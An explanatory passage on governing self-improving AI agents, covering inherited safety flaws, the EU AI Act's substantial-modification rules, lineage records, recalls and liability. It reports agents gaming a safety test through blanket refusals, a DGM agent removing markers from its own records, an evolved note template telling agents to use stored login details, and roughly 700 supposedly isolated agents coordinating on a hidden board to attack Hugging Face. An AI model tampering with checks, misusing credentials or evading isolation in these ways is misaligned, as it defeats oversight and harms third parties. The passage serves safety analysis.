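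The hack showed up in measurements of helpfulness, which wasn't part of the selection. Adding helpfulness to the score would have discouraged blanket refusals, but agents could then have started to exploit that test as well. Keeping some measures out of selection makes them more useful for checking the result.

Even a fairly accurate safety test can fail over many generations if it always misses the same thing. Suppose 10% of variants have an unsafe trait that gives them three offspring each instead of one, and a test removes nine tenths of these unsafe variants, leaving one for every 90 safe ones. If the test misses variants at random, the trait will die out, because on average only 0.3 of a survivor's three offspring will pass. But if the survivors passed because the test always misses their form of the trait, their offspring inherit that form and pass too. The unsafe share then rises from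 1% to 3%, 9%, 23% and 47% over four generations.

Testing current behaviour also doesn't protect backup safeguards. So and colleagues tried a rule that rejected any child whose harm rate over 120 runs exceeded a limit. All six agents remained protected, but five were one deletion away from losing that protection. Another rule removed each remaining safeguard in turn and required the agent to stay safe every time. It preserved more backups, but in the environment where safeguards used up steps, success on harmless tasks was 35 percentage points lower.

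It may be simpler to put safeguards where agents can't edit them, as *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends. When So and colleagues protected only the most important safeguard from editing, all six agents stayed safe, and success on harmless tasks was only five points lower.

This works only if the designer knows what to protect, because an edit elsewhere can undermine a rule without changing it. In three runs by So and colleagues, GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, kept every rule about login details word for word. But in two of those runs, it rewrote a template for notes to include an instruction to log in with whatever details were stored there. With the weaker model, the agents from those two runs misused login details in 2 and 5 of 40 trials, while the original agent never did so in 80.

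## Who answers for descendant agents, and how they can be tracked

People usually approve an agent because it has passed tests. If the agent produces descendants, someone has to decide how long the test results remain valid, find every descendant that inherited a flaw, and answer for any harm.

### When a descendant needs its own tests

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to rank applicants for shop jobs. The agent passed a full set of tests, and the retailer then let it improve itself. Its fortieth-generation descendant runs on the same foundation model but has two new tools, one for looking up applicants on the web and one for sending emails. There are at least four ways to decide whether the descendant is still the agent that passed.

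| Criterion | Does the descendant match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes | The approval still holds |
| Same code | No | The approval lapsed at the first edit |
| Same behaviour | Perhaps on the old tests, which never involved searching or emailing | Unclear |
| Same operator | Yes | The approval still holds |

Comparing only the weights is too lax, because a new scaffold can greatly change what the same model can do, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the DGM's tests.

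Comparing the code is too strict, since correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt would require a full retest. It can also miss important changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a recruiting tool whose risks may change while its own code stays the same, for example if the HR department lowers the cut-off for the shortlist or the vendor replaces the underlying model.

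A compromise would be to retest an agent once enough of its code has changed since its last tested ancestor. Comparing it only with its parent would miss changes that build up over generations. If each generation rewrites a random 2% of the code, each child differs from its parent by at most 2%, but only about 45% of the original code is left after 40 generations.

Behaviour matters most, but tests measure it imperfectly. If each generation's error rate is half a percentage point higher than its parent's, a test with 60 cases will almost never detect the difference, yet after 40 generations the error rate will have risen by 20 points. Old tests also can't show how an agent uses tools it gained after taking them.

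People who know an agent's operator know whom to contact, but they learn little about the agent's risk. If the retailer sold the original agent to another shop, the operator would change, but most of the test results would still apply.

These criteria probably suit different purposes. A full retest seems justified when a descendant gains a tool or permission, runs on a different model, or loses a safeguard. Smaller edits could accumulate up to a set limit before a full retest, with a short behavioural test for each generation in the meantime to catch edits that weaken a safeguard indirectly.

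### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own test for when a changed system counts as new. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A system changed in this way needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's legal duties.

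A change of scaffold alone can therefore be enough. Schnurr recommends that the official guidance list changes that may affect compliance, such as added tools, agent scaffolding and system prompts that unlock new abilities. The retailer's web search tool would probably count, because it supplies information about applicants that nobody considered in the original assessment. An edit that helps the agent read longer CVs probably would not count, as long as the agent's rankings stayed equally accurate and fair.

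The words "foresee or plan" allow providers to prepare for evolution. A provider could state in advance that the agent may rewrite its prompts and file-reading tools, but may not use new data sources or change the shortlist cut-off. Forty generations within those limits might need no new assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, which affects how much reassessment is needed later. But a plan as vague as "the agent may improve its tools" would make the assessment almost meaningless.

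Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a provider making a new assessment of a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. For evolving agents, this would let a provider reuse some of an ancestor's test results when assessing its child. But it is hard to know which aspects an edit affects, because an agent's prompts and tools can depend strongly on each other.

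The test also applies to only one system at a time. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and passes the result to others, which advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications afterwards. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The update may not be a substantial modification, but the other systems now receive scores unlike those they were tested on, and one of them might start to miss patients in danger. Agents that evolve separately but use each other's output could cause the same problem, even if each edit is an improvement.

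The Act's rules on substantial modification cover only high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, education or law enforcement. They would not normally cover a general coding agent like the DGM's unless someone used it for a high-risk purpose. The Act also exempts research and development before a system goes on the market or into service, although testing in real-world conditions can end the exemption. A company could therefore produce 40 generations of agents in its laboratory and assess only the one it released.

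The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. For recruitment and the other listed uses, they were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, *The National Law Review* reported that month. As of June, the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidance on substantial modification.

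### A threshold based on training compute

Separate rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose AI models, the kind that most agents call. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

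As an indicator, the Commission uses the amount of computing involved. The modifier should count as a provider if

training compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing.

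Editing a scaffold uses no training compute, so even 4,000 generations of edits would not reach the threshold. Changing the weights might not reach it either. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and each generation adds 10²¹ operations of further training. Forty generations would add about 0.13% of the original amount. Reaching a third would take 10,000 generations, even if every generation counted towards the same total.

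The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, says the threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. If that developer trains the model further, the result is legally still the same model.

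Rules about models can reasonably leave scaffolds to the rules about complete systems. But the system rules require a new assessment only for high-risk systems, so neither set requires one when changes to its scaffold make a general coding agent much more capable. The guidelines are also not binding: the Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

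### Developers' thresholds for self-improvement

Several AI companies have policies that tie precautions to how much their systems could speed up AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign of that would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has levels for accelerating and automating AI research.

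OpenAI's policy could apply to a new scaffold, because it covers agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. But the policy's thresholds are based on how capable a system is, not how much it has changed from an earlier one. A population could go through hundreds of generations without reaching the High threshold, and some of those generations could lose safeguards. The policy also doesn't bind an outside company that evolves scaffolds around an OpenAI model.

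Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, took accumulated changes into account. It required a new comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities, which would include better scaffolds. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, centres on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

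Companies write these policies themselves and can change them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

### What a lineage record has to hold

Any rule about descendants depends on knowing where each one came from. A useful record would have an entry like this for every variant:

| Item | Why someone might need it |
|---|---|
| Identifier of the variant | To match a running agent to its entry |
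| Parent | To find its ancestors and descendants |
| Other variants the editor read | To trace code that crossed from another lineage |
| Exact difference from the parent's code | To find the edit that introduced a fault |
| Model and version | To find every variant affected by a fault in the model |
| Test results, with the version of each test | To know which results are out of date |
| Approvals, with the approver's name and any conditions | To know who accepted which risks |
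| Where instances are running | To stop them |

Some archives delete old agents to make room for better ones, but each agent's record has to be kept, because an investigator may still need to know what a deleted agent passed on to its descendants. Variants that failed their tests should be recorded too, since they may show how a fault first appeared.

A standard technique can make such a record hard to falsify. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from all of a variant's files and its parent's hash. Changing even one character in the files changes the hash. If someone secretly altered the files of generation 10, its hash would no longer match the one on record, and recalculating it would change the hash of every later generation. Git, the software most programmers use to track changes, works in much the same way. This protects the record only if someone outside the system keeps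 a copy of the hashes, because anyone who controls the whole record could recalculate them all.

Zhang and colleagues kept much of this information for the DGM. They report that its archive held a complete lineage of code changes and test results, which let them examine a change afterwards or return to an earlier agent. For *Hyperagents*, the researchers also logged and published prompts, tool calls and failures. These details matter partly because the researchers used other companies' models. If a provider updates or withdraws a model, nobody can rerun an old variant exactly as it was.

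### Recalling a flaw

When a manufacturer finds a faulty part, it can recall the cars that contain it. Recalling agents by clade (the variant in which a flaw first appeared and all its descendants) is less precise, because descendants may inherit the flaw but can also lose it, and unrelated agents can acquire it.

Suppose agent P gains a tool for logging in to websites, and the tool also writes passwords to a file that anyone can read. By the time someone discovers this, the record contains:

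| Agent | Parent | What happened to the tool | Has the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | An earlier agent | The tool first appears | Yes |
| Q | P | Kept | Yes |
| R | P | Rewritten, which happened to remove the flaw | No |
| S | Q | Kept | Yes |
| T | R | Replaced with a copy of Q's version | Yes |
| U | R | Kept in R's version | No |
| V | M, in a separate lineage | Copied from S | Yes |
| W | V | Kept | Yes |

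P's clade contains six agents: P, Q, R, S, T and U. Recalling all of them would withdraw R and U unnecessarily and miss V and W. Checking only the direct line from P to the best agent would be worse, because it would overlook the side branches.

Copying like this could realistically happen. The meta agents in *Hyperagents* can read every earlier agent in the archive, and Group-Evolving Agents shares edits between lineages by design. In such systems, the list of parents doesn't show every way code can spread. An investigator would have to start with P's clade, add every agent whose editor had read a flawed variant, and then add the descendants of those agents.

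Searching these candidates for the faulty lines would find exact copies but miss versions that a language model had rewritten with the same mistake. Somebody would also have to run a test that can trigger the flaw. At the DGM's testing costs, one attempt at a SWE-bench task is about $6, so testing all 42 agents five times each would cost about $1,200. If the flaw appears in only one attempt in ten, five attempts would detect it in 41% of the affected agents. A 95% chance of detecting it in each affected agent would take 29 attempts per agent, or about $7,100 in total.

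In a recall, the operator has to find the flawed agents, shut down running instances and prevent the archive from offering flawed variants as parents. Editors should not be able to read the flawed code either, because they may copy it into new agents. The archive's old scores also need updating.

The operator then has to choose between repairing the agents and going back to an ancestor that predates the flaw. Going back is simple, but it gives up every improvement made since. In this case, the search could continue from R, which has most of the improvements and a working login tool. Keeping side branches can therefore help the search and also reduce the number of improvements lost in a recall.

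### Many instances and many descendants

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

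The immediate problem came from many agents acting together at the same time. Investigators of such an incident need to know which instance sent which message, and a lineage record doesn't show that. If all the instances run the same variant, they share a single entry in the record, and one correction to the variant will fix every copy once the operator restarts it.

A population of 1,200 descendants poses a different problem. Most of them may be folders on a disk, with no running instances to communicate with one another. The risk comes from their differences, because testing one may tell a developer little about another, and a correction that works in one may not fit another's code. A company could face both problems at once by running 20 instances of each of 60 variants. It would then have 60 designs to check and the actions of 1,200 agents to monitor.

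### Identifiers and registries

Alan Chan and colleagues have made the best-known proposals for tracking agents in use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers three measures: identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about the system. Someone dealing with the agent could then check its safety certificates, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident.

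For an evolving agent, the identifier would also have to point to the exact variant. Knowing that an email came from "the retailer's recruiting agent" isn't much help if that agent has changed 40 times. The variant's hash would be enough to find its entry in the lineage record, and from there its ancestors and test results.

Later papers discuss what else such a scheme would need. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers ways to link an agent's actions to a person or company, certify the agent's properties, report incidents and undo harmful actions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the systems people already use to log in to websites, so that an agent would carry a credential showing who had authorized it and what it was allowed to do on that person's behalf. If the credential comes from outside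 the agent and the service checks it, a self-modifying agent could gain a new tool without gaining permission to use it.

None of these measures proves that an agent is running the code it claims to run. A remote service receives only messages, and an altered agent could send the identifier of an approved one. Special hardware can confirm which software a computer has loaded, but this adds expense and doesn't show that the software is safe.

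Agents also evolve too quickly for a public registry to list every one usefully. The DGM produced a new agent about every four hours, and roughly half of its agents couldn't edit code. Registering them all would fill the registry with agents that nobody will ever use. A more practical rule would cover only deployed variants and require their developers to keep the full lineage and produce it after an incident. Most of the registry's expense would come from testing the variants, keeping their entries accurate and answering enquiries.

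Privacy is a more serious objection. If an agent shows the same identifier to a bank, a pharmacy and a newspaper, those organizations could combine their records of the person using it. The agent could instead show every service which variant is running, but use a different instance identifier for each one. Only the company that issued the identifiers could link them to a person, and only under legal rules, but its database would still be very sensitive.

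Open-source agents are the hardest for a registry to cover. Anyone can copy a published scaffold, delete the identifier and begin a new lineage on a private computer. Websites could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, which would give people a reason to keep the identifier. But this could also exclude legitimate users and give a few large companies control over who may run an agent. Such a rule wouldn't affect an agent that works only on its owner's files or passes itself off as a person. A registry can help cooperative developers find and fix mistakes, but offers much less protection against people who want to hide.

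### Limits on a population

Developers can also restrict what a population does, whether or not they can identify every member.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | How many variants a run can produce and test | A harmful variant can appear early |
| Cap on running agents | How much agents can do at once | Any number of generations, one after another |
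| Human approval before deployment | Which variants reach users | What variants do during the search |
| Evaluator and archive that agents can't edit | Direct tampering with scores and records | High scores earned in unwanted ways |

A budget is easy to enforce, but it is a crude measure of risk. The DGM agent that removed the markers from its own records was only two modifications away from the original agent. A fixed budget also buys more as prices fall. An ELITE run cost a tiny fraction of what the DGM's main run did, so a budget that once allowed one run might soon allow thousands. A limit on the number of generations between human reviews would not loosen as prices fall.

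A cap on how many agents can run at once would make an incident involving hundreds of instances less likely and give monitors less to watch. It would hardly affect a slow, continuous search, because a system restricted to one running agent could still work through 80 generations in a row.

If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of the DGM's 80 edits, approving them would take 40 hours, about half the reviewer's working time during a two-week run. A company with 100 such runs at once would need 50 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the variant to be deployed would take far less time, but the reviewer would have to understand the combined effect of all the edits since the last approval. *Hyperagents* warns that self-improving systems could change faster than people can audit them.

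Keeping the evaluator and archive out of the agents' reach takes little work. Everything the evaluator relies on must be protected too, including markers like those the DGM agent removed. Agents should be able to add entries to the archive but not change or delete existing ones. People also have to keep the evaluator up to date, since a fixed test may stop measuring what matters.

These limits address different failures, so a careful developer would combine them. If the developer could adopt only one, protecting the evaluator and archive would be a good choice, because budgets, approvals and recalls all depend on accurate records.

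### What the DGM and Hyperagents teams did

Both teams ran their agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can access. Zhang and colleagues set a time limit on each run, restricted internet access and didn't use the evolved agents in real software projects. The *Hyperagents* team also limited memory and computing power, blocked general access to outside networks and kept the final test tasks away from the agents.

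Both papers mention human oversight, but a person did not approve every change. Zhang and colleagues state that the DGM evaluated its modifications without human intervention. The researchers instead monitored scores and code changes, and they report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. This monitoring seems proportionate for agents that only attempted programming tasks inside a sandbox, but it would be much weaker protection for a system that released its own updates to customers.

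The teams are fairly open about the limits of these measures. Zhang and colleagues are confident that their experiments were never unsafe, but write that scaled-up versions could be. They suggest giving a future system a part that it can't modify, which could evaluate the rest and shut it down. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that hiding the test tasks doesn't prevent agents from exploiting the training tasks, and that its safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as systems improve.

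These safeguards are also in some tension with the teams' research goals. *Hyperagents* says that keeping the evaluation and the choice of parents fixed, as in its main experiments, makes the work safer and more stable. But it also calls letting agents modify both a promising direction for future work, because the fixed parts limit how far the system can improve itself. Researchers who do this will have to replace this safeguard with another.

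Sakana AI, which helped develop the DGM, has since set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. In its announcement, the company lists failures from two years of building such systems, including modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment and agents that found ways around their constraints. It calls these failures the central engineering problem of the field. The announcement gives no failure rates, but the failures suggest that a descendant should not be released just because it passes a benchmark.

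### Dividing responsibility

Suppose the retailer's fortieth-generation agent uses its web search tool to find an applicant's posts about an illness, then ranks her lower because of them. No person wrote the tool or told the agent to consider her health. At least four parties contributed to the result: the company that made the model, the designer of the self-improvement loop, the retailer that operates the agent, and the manager who used its ranking.

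The AI Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or other body, so an agent can't be legally responsible under the Act. Someone else therefore has to answer for changes an agent makes to itself.

There is a strong case that the designer of the loop is partly responsible. According to Li and colleagues, people supplied the DGM's first agent and its tools, the benchmarks, the sandbox, and the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, while agents supplied the individual changes. The designer could have predicted that a system scored only on the accuracy of its rankings would look for more information about applicants, though not that it would use this particular search tool. The designer could also have checked new variants for discrimination before accepting them.

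The retailer decided to use the agent on real applicants and gave it access to the web. The retailer was also in the best position to notice that the agent had changed since its approval. If the retailer ran the loop itself and the new tool was a substantial modification, it would become the provider under the AI Act once the high-risk duties apply. If the vendor ran the loop and released each new version as an update, the vendor would remain the provider, and the retailer would have fewer duties.

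The model maker is further removed, since it may not know that the search tool exists and its model would have worked with thousands of other scaffolds. Its share of the responsibility would be larger if the fault came from the model, for example if the model tended, in any scaffold, to treat illness as a sign of unreliability. The fault could then affect every lineage built on the model, and only the model maker could correct the weights. A company that provides its model over the internet can also cut off a dangerous agent's access, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

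The manager might share responsibility for relying on the ranking without checking it, but users often can't tell which generation of an agent they are using or what has changed. It would be unfair to expect a manager to detect a fault that the retailer's own tests had missed.

Responsibility is less clear when an agent takes on a new purpose by itself. Under the AI Act, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. This would apply to a company that turned a general office assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants. But an assistant with access to the company's files might start ranking applicants as a step in a larger task, without anyone having chosen that use. Schnurr argues that the rule is poorly suited to such cases and asks for further guidance.

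A lineage can also pass through several companies. One might publish an agent, a second might evolve it for 20 generations, and a third might copy the result and evolve it for 20 more. If the harmful tool first appeared in generation 12, the second company's loop produced it, and the third company released a descendant without catching it. A court could establish those facts from a signed record of each generation. Without one, each company could blame another's edits, and the applicant would have little chance of proving which of them was wrong.
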